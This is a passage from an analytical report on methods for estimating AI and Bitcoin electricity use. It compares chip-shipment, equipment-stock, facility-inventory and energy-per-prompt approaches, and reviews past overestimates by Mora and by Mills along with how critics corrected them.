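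The wafer counts are uncertain too. TSMC said it had more than doubled its capacity in 2024, which fits the analysts' 2.6-fold increase but would also fit a threefold one.

### The projection for the end of 2025

The 46 to 82 TWh estimate is what hardware made in 2023 and 2024 would use if all of it ran throughout 2025. It excludes hardware made in 2025, so it is not a forecast for that year. To project power demand at the end of 2025, de Vries-Gao assumed that TSMC would double its packaging capacity again, as it had said it would, and that the power demand of the new hardware would double too. The 2024 hardware accounts for about 6.8 of the 9.4 GW, so 2025 production would add about 13.7 GW and bring the total to 23 GW, nearly half the average power demand of all data centres in 2024.

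Running 23 GW for a full year would use 201 TWh, but hardware made during 2025 could run for only part of that year. If the new hardware came into use evenly from January to December, the method would give about 142 TWh for 2025.

The assumption that power doubles with wafers is doubtful, because Nvidia was moving from Hopper to Blackwell chips. A Hopper wafer yields 29 chips of 700 W each, or 20.3 kW in total. A Blackwell wafer yields 14 chips of 1,000 W each by Morgan Stanley's estimate, or 14 kW. If Nvidia had switched entirely from Hopper to Blackwell while doubling its wafers, the total power of the chips it produced each year would have risen by 38%. At de Vries-Gao's own figure of seven chips per wafer, it would have fallen. He warned that poor yields from the new packaging could slow growth, but the 23 GW figure is not adjusted for this.

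The method also works only if packaging is the scarcest step in production. The IEA reports that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators use, has since developed and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. When memory is scarcer than packaging, TSMC's packaging capacity gives only an upper limit on the number of accelerators.

### Adding up the servers in use

Equipment-stock models cover all data centres. They start from servers shipped in past years, remove those old enough to have been retired, and multiply the rest by an average power:

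electricity = Σ (servers of each type in use × average power per server) × PUE

Storage and network equipment add to this total. The best-known American model is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's. Its 2024 report estimated electricity use at 176 TWh in 2023, the base year, and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) attributes the width of that range to assumptions about hardware deployment and cooling.

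The laboratory also converted the range to power by assuming that data centres use half their capacity on average, which gave 74 to 132 GW. A load factor of 65% would lower this to 57 to 102 GW for the same energy. The difference at the upper end is 30 GW, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors.

The 2026 update by Smith and colleagues has replaced those figures with 192 TWh for 2024 and 649 TWh for 2030. It is more explicit about how hard servers run, but it still relies on assumed values. Its higher assumptions for idle draw and inference utilisation would add 133 TWh in 2030, more than two thirds of what all US data centres used in 2024.

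Cooling is easier to estimate, partly because computing has moved into large buildings with similar owners. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of server electricity used in companies' own server rooms fell from more than 60% in 2014 to nearly 10% in 2023. By 2028, hyperscale sites, the largest class, and colocation sites, whose owners rent out space, should account for over 90%. Large modern sites usually have a lower PUE than small server rooms, and there are far fewer of them to study.

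The IEA applies the same approach to the whole world. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 report, projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030, with use by servers that contain accelerators growing by 30% a year. The 2026 update raises the 2030 projection only to 950 TWh, although the largest technology companies were expected to increase their capital spending by 75% in 2026. The IEA judged that shortages of memory, electrical equipment and grid connections would offset the extra spending.

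Those shortages provide a kind of outside check on the model. In the agency's central case, manufacturers ship about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, and analysts estimate that memory factories can support at most about 25 GW a year through 2027. The agency can compare only a small part of the total with company reports. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total, and even within that sum, the agency derived Amazon's figure from its water use.

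Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the IEA, the Berkeley laboratory and de Vries-Gao all rely on production estimates from market researchers or financial analysts. If those sources share an error, it will affect all the models' results.

In *Position*, a paper on how to account for the resources AI uses, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) also object that studies of this kind make assumptions about hardware utilisation and efficiency that are too general to show what a particular AI model adds or what a more efficient one saves. This matters little for estimating last year's electricity use but more for projecting 2030's, because a planner who hears that developers have halved the energy per answer cannot tell which number in the projection to change.

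### Data centres one at a time

Shipment figures do not show where servers went or whether they were plugged in. Facility inventories start from buildings instead. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,132 US data centres that operated between September 2023 and August 2024, and concludes that they used more than 4% of the country's electricity. That is close to the Berkeley laboratory's total for 2023, which supports both estimates for data centres as a whole, but not any estimate of AI's share.

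Separating AI from other uses is harder because operators rarely announce what a building is for. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled a worldwide list of 9,946 data centres from operators' web pages, government and utility records, certification documents and maps. Only 181 had public evidence specific enough to show that they ran AI or were built for it.

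The researchers trained a program on those sites to recognise typical features, such as high power per rack and liquid cooling, and used the resulting rules to find similar buildings. To count borderline sites in part, they repeated the classification 5,000 times with the evidence slightly altered and weighted each one by the share of runs that classified it as AI. By 2030, 391 sites qualify, making up 4% of the list and 29% of its power capacity.

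The next problem is each site's power. Xie, Bistline and colleagues set an order of preference in advance, and use a lower-ranked source only when the better ones are missing:

1. Power that the operator reports for the computers, or a validated figure for the whole site.
2. The number of racks (the cabinets that hold servers) multiplied by a typical power per rack.
3. The floor area of the computer rooms multiplied by a typical power per square foot.
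4. Estimates from the building as a whole, or from incomplete rack data.
5. The number of accelerators multiplied by the power of each, including its share of the server.
6. A published power figure that does not make clear what it covers.

The full scheme has nine routes. A fixed order avoids the upward bias of always choosing the largest figure.

Reported power ranks first because floor area is an unreliable guide to power use. A computer room of 10,000 square metres (about 107,600 square feet) draws 16 MW at 150 watts per square foot and 65 MW at 600. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* sets no minimum floor area for its sites because newer AI buildings can pack far more power into the same space than older cloud ones. Rack counts are unreliable for the same reason. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold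 between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, so a typical figure for power per rack from a few years ago could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Counting chips may be a more direct method for a single well-documented building. If each Hopper chip draws 700 W and the rest of the server adds 79%, 100,000 chips need about 125 MW before cooling. But a press release may give the number of chips that an owner has ordered or plans to install, and the formula would count them as chips in operation.

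The inventory then converts power to annual electricity:

energy = 8,760 × power × realisation × ramp × load factor × PUE

The realisation factor is the share of a planned site that the researchers expect its owner to complete, given how far the project has got. The ramp accounts for sites filling gradually. A site that takes three years to fill counts for a third of its power in the first year, two thirds in the second and all of it from the third. The PUE applies only when the power figure covers the computers alone.

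For 2024 this gives 13.8 GW of capacity and 57.2 TWh, of which 38.0 TWh is in the United States. For 2030 it gives 48.5 GW and about 250 TWh. These figures imply that the sites use an average of 47% of their capacity in 2024 and 59% in 2030. If they stayed at 47%, the 2030 figure would be about 200 TWh, so the assumed rise accounts for about 50 TWh of the projection. Some rise is reasonable, because many sites were new in 2024 and still filling up.

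A few very large projects affect the 2030 total almost as much. Four campuses in Texas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania account for 10.1 GW of it, so delays at two of them could lower the total by several gigawatts.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues put a 90% range of 54.8 to 59.1 TWh around the 2024 estimate, which is only about 4% either way. They obtained it by varying load factors, filling times, PUE and similar inputs while holding directly reported power figures fixed. They state that the range leaves out uncertainty about which buildings are AI sites. Buildings with no public evidence of AI stay in the list as unresolved rather than being ruled out, and the AI total omits any that the rules did not pick up. The true uncertainty must therefore be much larger than 4%, and the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

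### Chips that are not running

A shipment model counts an accelerator from the year it leaves the factory, even if its owner still lacks the building, cooling or grid connection needed to run it. De Vries-Gao warned that companies might struggle to deploy their hardware, since Google had already described a "power capacity crisis". In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in inventory it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings near a power supply.

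When production doubles every year, a delay between making AI hardware and running it has a large effect on estimated electricity use. Under de Vries-Gao's assumptions, 2025 use is about 142 TWh if hardware starts running as soon as it leaves the factory, but about 90 TWh if it starts six months later. This reduction of more than a third is larger than the effect of varying the load factor or PUE across his ranges, but his calculation does not account for the delay. On these numbers, the step from chips made to chips running is the least certain one in any estimate for a year of rapid growth.

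Cambridge's Bitcoin index had a related fault in 2021, when it counted old machines that had no space to run. Cambridge corrected it using trade records and the public hashrate, but people estimating AI's electricity use have no record of the total computing power in operation.

Estimates based on chip production also depend on when chips stop being counted. De Vries-Gao assumed that no chips had been retired, but data-centre chips last only one to three years according to the headline of the news item he cites for his load factor, from the market researcher TrendForce. If all the 2023 hardware had been retired by 2025, his upper estimate would fall from 9.4 to 6.8 GW.

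The assumed lifetime of chips matters more when shipments grow slowly. If shipments double every year, chips from the last three years make up 90% of those from the last five, so cutting the assumed life from five years to three removes only 10% of the stock. In the IEA's central case, accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. At that rate, the same change removes 31%. The effect on electricity is smaller because older chips each draw less power, but a wrong lifetime that had little effect on estimates for 2024 could distort those for 2030 considerably.

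Estimators of AI demand can replace the profitability test used for Bitcoin with a test of whether a company has spare power. An owner whose building is full can install new chips only by removing old ones, so a new shipment adds less than its full power to the total. Where grid connections are scarce, the power available at the sites may be a better guide to total use than the number of chips sold, which is a good reason to keep facility inventories alongside shipment models.

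Inventories have a similar problem, because new sites fill gradually and counting their contracted power as load would overstate it. The ramp and realisation factors are meant to correct for this, but they are averages for types of project, and a particular building may fill much faster or slower. The IEA tracks construction by satellite, and found that the capacity of specialised AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months. Satellite tracking can confirm that a building exists, but it is less useful for estimating how many of the servers inside are working.

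### Accelerators, servers or buildings

Part of the disagreement about AI's electricity use comes from the word "AI". De Vries-Gao's own figures show how much the definition can change. All of these use the same load factor and PUE:

| What counts as AI | Nvidia and AMD only | All TSMC packaging customers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 3.0 GW (26 TWh) | 5.2 GW (46 TWh) |
| Whole servers | 5.3 GW (46 TWh) | 9.4 GW (82 TWh) |

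The largest of the four figures is three times the smallest, even though no measurement is in dispute. Two of them are 46 TWh but describe different things, so a reader who compares the totals could wrongly conclude that they agree.

Counting whole data centres gives a different figure again. The IEA defines AI-focused data centres as those with large numbers of accelerated servers. It expects them to use about 465 TWh in 2030, triple their 2025 use, which was 50% higher than in 2024. That implies about 150 TWh in 2025 and 100 TWh in 2024. For 2024, Xie, Bistline and colleagues estimate 57 TWh. VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), a news release about de Vries-Gao's later work, puts AI applications at 15% to 20% of data-centre electricity that year, or 62 to 83 TWh.

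An AI building also contains ordinary processors and storage, and may host websites. The inventory counts all the electricity of a mixed site that qualifies for full weight, but none of the electricity used by AI servers in a building that does not qualify. It states that its weights do not measure the share of a site's electricity that AI uses. Estimates based on accelerated servers avoid the problem of mixed sites, but they miss AI that runs on ordinary processors and include accelerators that do other work.

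Both figures count buildings, so differences in definition alone can't confidently explain the gap between 57 and 100 TWh. The inventory is probably too low because evidence is missing. A shipment model is more likely to be too high, because it can include chips still waiting for power. If so, the true figure for AI buildings in 2024 lies between the two. For 2025, de Vries-Gao's assumptions give 142 TWh, which is close to the IEA's 150 TWh, but this is weak confirmation. His figure leaves out hardware made before 2023 and the other equipment in the buildings, and its allowance for 2025 production depends on the doubtful doubling.

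### What the estimators asked companies to disclose

De Vries-Gao called analysts' estimates a last resort. He warned that they might be biased and that outsiders could not easily check the private models behind them, and he offered his result as a starting point for further work. He argued that if the large technology companies each reported how much of their electricity goes to AI, as Google used to, the combined figures would cover a significant share of the world's AI computing and replace most of his chain of assumptions. Chip suppliers could also help by publishing production figures, but client confidentiality usually prevents this. He concluded that regulators would have to require at least some of the companies involved to be more open.

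He did not expect the European Union's AI Act to be enough. It requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose the energy used for training, but inference accounted for most of Google's AI electricity use between 2019 and 2021.

De Vries-Gao's follow-up study, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, found little improvement. Environmental reports still do not separate AI from other work, and often do not let a reader determine how a company's data centres perform as a whole. EHN's summary of the study, *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs*, quotes its view that further disclosures "are urgently required". In July 2026 he had the same problem with water. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports his calculation that generating Meta's electricity used about 24 times as much water as its data centres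 did. He could not say whether that was typical, because other companies do not publish comparable figures.

The IEA asks technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically and to work with grid operators on demand projections. It also says it will monitor the sector closely and update its figures often, because AI's efficiency, its adoption and the tasks people give it are changing quickly. Xie, Bistline and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of behind-the-meter generation, including its capacity and fuel use. They project that this generation will supply 20% of the electricity used by US AI sites by 2030, and utility records would not show it.

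A company's energy total would establish its past electricity use but would not be enough to project future use. Projecting from chip shipments also requires knowing how many of the accelerators delivered each year have been installed and switched on, and how many old ones have been removed.

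## Projections built on growth in use: Bitcoin payments and AI queries

A shipment model can look only as far ahead as someone can guess the shipments. Some researchers start from use instead. They estimate the electricity behind one payment or one query, assume how many there will be, and multiply:

electricity = number of uses × electricity per use

This calculation is appealing largely because anyone can do it without data from the industry. But it gives the right answer only if more use requires more electricity, and if the figure for electricity per use is correct and still holds in the year of the projection. The best-known projection for Bitcoin met none of these conditions.

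### Bitcoin and the 2°C limit

In October 2018, *Nature Climate Change* published *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C*, by Mora, Rollins and five colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi. The paper projected that Bitcoin could by itself emit enough carbon dioxide to push warming past the Paris climate agreement's limit in less than three decades.

They first estimated emissions for 2017. For each block mined that year, they calculated the expected number of guesses from the difficulty. They then picked a mining machine at random from a list of 62, multiplied the guesses by that machine's electricity use per guess, and applied the average emissions per unit of electricity in the country where the winning pool was based. The total was 69 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent. Repeating the random draw 1,000 times changed the total by only about 0.4 Mt, but that spread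 reflects only the random choice of machines and doesn't account for errors in the list.

For the future, they looked at how fast 40 other technologies had spread in the United States, from the flush toilet to social media. They set the first year of use of each to year one and fitted curves to the average and to the slower and faster cases. Bitcoin, they assumed, would follow those curves until it handled all of the world's 314.2 billion cashless payments a year. To get the emissions of a future year, they drew 2017 blocks at random until the blocks contained enough payments. This amounts to a simple multiplication. Bitcoin handled about 104 million payments in 2017, so each one accounted for about 665 kg:

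emissions in a year = Bitcoin payments that year × 665 kg

They kept the 665 kg fixed for a century. Cumulative emissions then reached 231 billion tonnes of carbon after 11 years in the fast case, 16 in the median case and 22 in the slow one. That total is the low end of the range at which warming passes 2°C in climate models.

The projection implies an implausible amount of electricity use. The article's 2017 estimate implies 114 TWh, which the article did not report, and this works out to about 1,100 kWh per payment. At that rate, 314.2 billion payments would need about 345,000 TWh a year, roughly ten times what the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030. At 5 cents per kWh, the power would cost $17 trillion a year, whereas miners earned $3.4 billion in 2017.

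### What the critics found

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the model in *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*. They reproduced the 69 Mt figure exactly using the published code. Mora's group had not released code for the projection, so the critics had to infer its steps, but their version crossed the threshold in the same years.

Their most basic objection was that the number of payments does not determine the amount of mining, because the difficulty adjustment keeps the network at about six blocks an hour however many payments each block holds. Drawing blocks from 2017 until they held a year's 314.2 billion payments implies mining about 18,000 blocks an hour. Under Bitcoin's rules, the usual six blocks an hour would each have to hold about six million payments. Blocks of that size would slow communication across the network but would not take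 more guesses to mine.

The adoption curves also required sudden jumps. Bitcoin payments had grown by between 1.3 and 2.3 times a year over the previous five years, and in 2018 they fell by 22%. The last column below applies the model's 1,100 kWh per payment:

| Case | Payments assumed | Increase over 2017 | Implied electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 78 billion in 2019 | 750-fold | 86,000 TWh |
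| Median | 11 billion in 2020 | 108-fold | 12,000 TWh |
| Slow | 8 billion in 2023 | 76-fold | 8,800 TWh |

Cambridge's index estimated that the network used electricity at an annual rate of about 113 TWh in 2023, so even the slow-case projection was nearly 80 times too high.

Part of the jump arose because Mora's group dated each of the other technologies from the first year in their data rather than its first year of use. Electric power starts in 1908, when 10% of American households already had it, although Thomas Edison began selling it in Manhattan in 1882. The car starts in 1915 instead of 1901, and running water starts 57 years late. Leaving out the slow early years makes every curve steep from the start. Bitcoin, with 0.03% of cashless payments, was still in the early stage that the curves left out.

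The list of machines inflated the 2017 estimate. Mora and colleagues described it as containing only hardware that was "economically profitable by modern standards", but the oldest models dated from early 2013. The plain average of the 62 efficiency figures is about 2,150 J/TH, some 22 times the 98 J/TH of the Antminer S9, which was also on the list. The 14 least efficient machines account for 72% of that average. Weighting every model equally made this worse, as it later did in Cambridge's index. The Klondike, for example, counted as much as the S9, although it makes only 5 billion guesses a second and it would take 2,800 of them to match one S9.

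Masanet and colleagues removed every machine that earned less than 5 cents for each kWh it used, which they considered the lowest realistic running cost. This lowered the estimate of electricity use in 2017 from 114 to 28 TWh. With a cutoff of 1 cent, which is implausibly low, the estimate still fell to 62 TWh. The original article had also applied 2014 data on power grids to 2017, and updating them lowered emissions per kWh by 9%. The 5-cent cutoff and the newer grid data together cut the estimate of 2017 emissions from 69 to 15.7 Mt.

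Houy (2019), in the same journal, ran the profitability test separately and got 15.5 Mt, with a range of 2.9 to 35.1 Mt depending on which of the profitable machines miners ran. Only 12 of the 62 machines would have covered their electricity costs all year, and a rational miner would have switched off 14 others more than 99% of the time. Under Mora's assumptions, miners would have spent $6.4 billion on electricity to earn $3.4 billion.

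The two corrected figures nearly match, but both teams kept the original list and gave the remaining machines equal weight, so both figures could contain the same error. The corrected 28 TWh is probably still too high. Bevand's best guess for January 2018 was a rate of 18.4 TWh a year, even though the network was larger then than it had been for most of 2017. Using national average emissions may also make the carbon figure too high, since the IEA reported that about 80% of Chinese mining took place in Sichuan, a province with abundant hydropower.

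Masanet and colleagues then reran the whole projection with profitable machines, the IEA's outlook for cleaner grids and corrected starting dates. The new projection did not cross the threshold until some time between 2075 and 2110. They did not present those dates as a forecast, because the corrected version still assumed that payments drive electricity use and that mining machines never improve.

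### How far the "what if" reply answers them

In a reply in the same journal, Mora and colleagues defended the work as a "what if" scenario. Their original wording gives this some support, since they had written that they could not predict Bitcoin's fate and had made the result conditional on Bitcoin spreading as other technologies had. The University of Hawaiʻi's press release, *Bitcoin can push global warming above 2°C in a couple decades* (2018), stated the condition in its first sentence but not in its headline.

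A scenario may assume something unlikely, so the reply fairly answers the complaint that Bitcoin would never replace all other cashless payments. It does not excuse the misdated curves, which were supposed to show how other technologies had actually spread but did so inaccurately.

The reply also defends the fixed fuel mix reasonably well. The researchers stated that assumption openly and gave reasons for it. Miners can move between countries, and the IEA expected fossil fuels to supply 55% to 65% of electricity over the relevant period. The assumption's effect was modest compared with that of the error in the list of machines. Holding the machines' efficiency constant is much harder to defend. The best model on the researchers' list was about 100 times as efficient as the worst, and manufacturers had released the two within about five years of each other.

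The estimate for 2017 was a claim about a year that had already ended, so treating it as a hypothetical scenario does not make it correct.

The reply also does not resolve the problem with using payments as the driver of electricity use. Even if every assumption about adoption is correct, adoption does not directly determine how much electricity Bitcoin uses. Mora and colleagues suggested saving electricity by putting more payments in each block, but this would lower the electricity per payment without changing the total. Wider use could still raise consumption indirectly if it pushed up the price of bitcoin and attracted miners. A useful scenario would therefore start from a price, as the US Department of Energy's projection for American mining did.

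### Half the grid for computers

Koomey, one of Masanet's co-authors, had spent years on a similar claim about the internet. In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by its columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills. They wrote that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that all computers together used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) contains the article and the emails that followed, in which Lovins, an energy analyst, pressed Mills for his calculations.

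The estimate again multiplied a number of devices by the electricity each one used. Huber and Mills put a personal computer and its accessories at 1,000 watts and said that 12 hours a week online implied about 1,000 kWh a year. At 1,000 watts, 12 hours a week comes to 624 kWh. The more serious error was the wattage, because a computer with its monitor used about 150 watts.

Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, checked the report by Mills that lay behind the article, item by item:

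| Item | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | About five sites share a server, which draws 0.3 kW, not 1.5 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's figure for electricity per minute of calls |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts, not 1,000 |
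| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts, and 7 hours a week online, not 12 |
| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | Actual draw of 0.05 to 0.3 kW, not 1 kW |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per computer, not 1,500 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | |

For some items Mills had confused a machine's nameplate power with its actual draw, which is typically a half to a third as high. His figure for mainframes would have been right for one of the most powerful supercomputers in the world. Some of the corrections were also rough, such as the assumption of five sites per server, and the memo presented its results as preliminary. A fuller study the next year supported them. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey 2000) estimates that all office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of American electricity, compared with Mills's 13%.

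The memo did not cover the projection for the following decade, but the article's own numbers are enough to test it. If 290 TWh was 8% of the total, the country used about 3,600 TWh, and computers used about 470. Huber and Mills said that total use was growing by 3% a year, which would add about 1,250 TWh in ten years. Even if computers had accounted for all of that growth, their share would have reached only 35%. For computers to reach half, all other electricity use would have had to fall by more than a fifth.

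Koomey also cited national figures from the head of the EIA showing that electricity sales grew by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year after that, as internet use took off. A surge of the size Mills described should have been visible in these figures.

The 8% figure spread anyway. Bryce wrote in the magazine *Interactive Week* that it had appeared in reports from investment banks and gas companies, and George W. Bush repeated it in a campaign speech on energy in 2000. Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association, and Koomey's employer received funding from the Environmental Protection Agency, which promoted efficient computers. The dispute did not depend on either man's sponsors, because anyone could measure a computer's power use with a meter. By 2010, according to slides from NASEO, an association of state energy officials,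 data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity.

### Two AI projections from 2023

Projections based on growth in use returned after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, estimated how much electricity Google would use if it answered every search with a similar model. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that this would take 512,821 Nvidia servers with eight accelerators each. At 6.5 kW per server, they would use 80 GWh a day, or 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. Another firm's estimate of 400,000 servers gave 22.8 TWh a year. At nine billion searches a day, the two estimates work out to 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per search.

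These figures per search come from an assumed number of servers running at full power all day, not from measurements, so multiplying them by the number of searches only returns the assumed total. De Vries also gave a lower figure of about 3 Wh for a chatbot request, using two methods. He divided the rated daily consumption of ChatGPT's estimated 3,617 servers by 195 million requests a day. He also multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for an ordinary search by ten, because Alphabet's chairman had said that an AI answer might cost ten times as much. The match between the two results is weak evidence for the figure, because cost includes much more than electricity.

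De Vries thought the all-searches case unlikely because Nvidia could not make the servers quickly and they would cost Google about $100 billion. He preferred a projection based on server shipments. Nvidia expected to deliver 100,000 AI servers in 2023, which would use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year at full load. By 2027 it might ship 1.5 million a year, which would draw 9.75 to 15.3 GW and use 85 to 134 TWh a year. He left out cooling, which would raise the total, and noted that servers would run below full load, which would lower it.

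De Vries's search projection now looks far too high per request. Google has since put its median text prompt at 0.24 Wh, a figure derived from its own systems and about a thirtieth of de Vries's range for a search. Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues write in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large systems run. But TechRound reports about 5 trillion searches a year, about 50% more than de Vries assumed. Those searches would use 34 to 45 TWh a year at his figures per search and about 1.2 TWh at 0.24 Wh each, although an AI search answer may use more or less than a chatbot prompt.

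Cost, which de Vries considered the strongest obstacle, turned out to be a weaker one than he thought. The largest technology companies' capital spending in 2025 alone was more than four times that sum.

De Vries's shipment projection has held up much better and may prove too low. The IEA's central case for 2030 implies that manufacturers shipped about 9 GW of accelerated servers in 2025, if power grows in step with shipments. That is already close to the bottom of his range for 2027. His later chip-packaging figures also suggest the projection may be too low. Nvidia and AMD hardware made in 2024 had a rated power of about 5 GW, and the doubling he assumed for 2025, though doubtful, would have brought that year's production to about 10 GW. In 2023 he expected packaging to limit supply for several years, but TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024.

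### Energy per prompt times prompts

Google's figure made it popular again to multiply energy per query by the number of queries, this time with a reassuring result. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At 0.24 Wh each, that is 0.6 GWh a day, or about 0.22 TWh a year, equivalent to a constant draw of 25 MW. The lowest chip-based estimate for all AI in 2025 is 46 TWh, about 200 times as much.

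OpenAI's figure of 2.5 billion messages a day is out of date. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026, up from 700 million when OpenAI gave that figure, and that OpenAI has not published a newer daily count. At the same number of messages per user, the total would be about 3.6 billion a day. Each user may also be sending more messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Applying that increase to all users gives 5.4 billion a day, which is a high estimate because new users keep joining.

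Longer answers affect electricity use more than extra messages do. Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*, a company blog post, cites Microsoft research in which generating 15 times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working out an answer) raised the median energy about 13-fold. The same increase would raise Google's median to about 3.1 Wh per prompt.

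| Messages a day | Wh per message | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 3.6 billion | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5.4 billion | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 5.4 billion | 3.1 (long reasoning every time) | 6.1 |

Even the last row is 13% of the lowest chip-based estimate, 46 TWh. To reach that total with 2.5 billion messages a day, each message would need about 50 Wh, which nobody has proposed for a text prompt.

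The calculation multiplies Google's energy figure by OpenAI's message count, although the two companies run different models on different hardware. It also uses a median where a total requires a mean. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and a tenth prompt uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is about 1.2 Wh, five times as high. A few very long tasks could therefore raise the true total a great deal without changing Google's published median.

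Most of the gap, though, comes from what the multiplication leaves out. The most obvious omission is training, which accounted for about 40% of Google's AI energy from 2019 to 2021, going by the 60% that de Vries reports for inference. ChatGPT is also only one company's service, while the chip totals cover every buyer of accelerators, including Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies. Much AI work doesn't involve a chatbot. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, AI took 10% to 15% of the 18.3 TWh of electricity Google used, or about 1.8 to 2.7 TWh, which is roughly ten times the 0.22 TWh.

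Generating a video takes far more computing than generating a paragraph of text. Agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, may call a model hundreds of times after a single instruction. Servers also draw power when idle, and companies install capacity for peak hours and for growth they expect.

Some of the gap may exist because the chip-based estimates count hardware that was not yet running, but that could not explain a factor of 200. Even if half the hardware had been unused, the lower estimate would still be 23 TWh.

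The two figures are compatible. A person deciding whether to worry about asking a chatbot a question should use the energy per prompt, and 0.24 Wh is very little. A utility deciding how many power plants to build should use the total, because it also has to supply the training runs and idle servers. It is a mistake to cite the prompt figure as evidence that data centres need little power, or to divide the total by the number of chatbot messages and present the result as the energy used by one question.

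Multiplying energy per use by the number of uses is still sounder for AI than it was for Bitcoin, because more queries need more computing, whereas more payments do not need more mining. An analyst who knew the mean energy and the number of requests for every kind of AI task could estimate the energy used for inference well. But companies publish these figures for very few tasks, and the figures change quickly. Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt in 12 months, according to Brainpool AI. Holding the earlier figure constant for that year would have repeated Mora's error, and the overestimate would have been larger than any that a year of efficiency gains in Bitcoin's machines could have caused.

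A projection that includes efficiency gains but keeps use constant will be too low if cheaper answers lead to more use, the rebound that de Vries warned of.

### Overestimates in the past and forecasts today

The mistakes in the 1999 and 2018 forecasts do not show that large forecasts for AI are also wrong. In *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, Koomey advised readers not to treat Mills as a serious participant in the debate when he returned with similar claims, but that advice was based on Mills's own record and does not apply to other people's forecasts.

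The period between the two scares shows why sceptics expected efficiency gains to offset growth in use. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption* cites a 2020 study, also led by Masanet, which found that computing work in data centres grew more than fivefold between 2010 and 2018 while their electricity use rose by 6%. A projection that assumed constant energy per unit of work would have been about five times too high.

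But that record stopped being a good guide soon afterwards. The usual estimate for 2018 is 205 TWh worldwide, about half of the IEA's figure for 2024, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the estimates come from different models. A projection that extended the flat trend from 2018 would have missed an increase larger than the total electricity use of many countries.

The corrected estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use in 2017 was 28 TWh at most, and recent Cambridge results imply that it has since grown to about 190 TWh. Mora's critics were right about the method, but a planner who took their criticism to mean that mining would stay small would have underestimated its electricity use by a factor of nearly seven.

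Scientists corrected the earlier claims by checking inputs such as the power a computer draws, the age of a mining machine and the number of blocks mined in an hour. The same checks apply to AI, and they do not always lead to lower estimates. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Koomey corrected Mills's numbers and which also issued the critique of Mora, now projects in its reference case that American data centres will more than triple their electricity use between 2024 and 2030.

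## Metered workloads and observed sites

A power meter could settle the dispute over Mills's figures for computers. Direct measurement can also replace several of the guesses in AI estimates. Researchers have measured the electricity AI servers use while running, and Google has done the same for one of its own services. Analysts estimate the size of whole sites from satellite images. Grid operators hold the best evidence, which is the meter readings from the sites, and the Texas operator has published some of it.

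### Single machines

A miner can measure a machine's efficiency using a power meter and the machine's reported guess rate. Most published estimates instead use manufacturers' data sheets, which auditors have seldom checked and which ignore how owners tune their machines. Any error in these efficiency figures directly affects the estimated total. Testing more machines would correct the data sheets but would not show which settings other owners choose.

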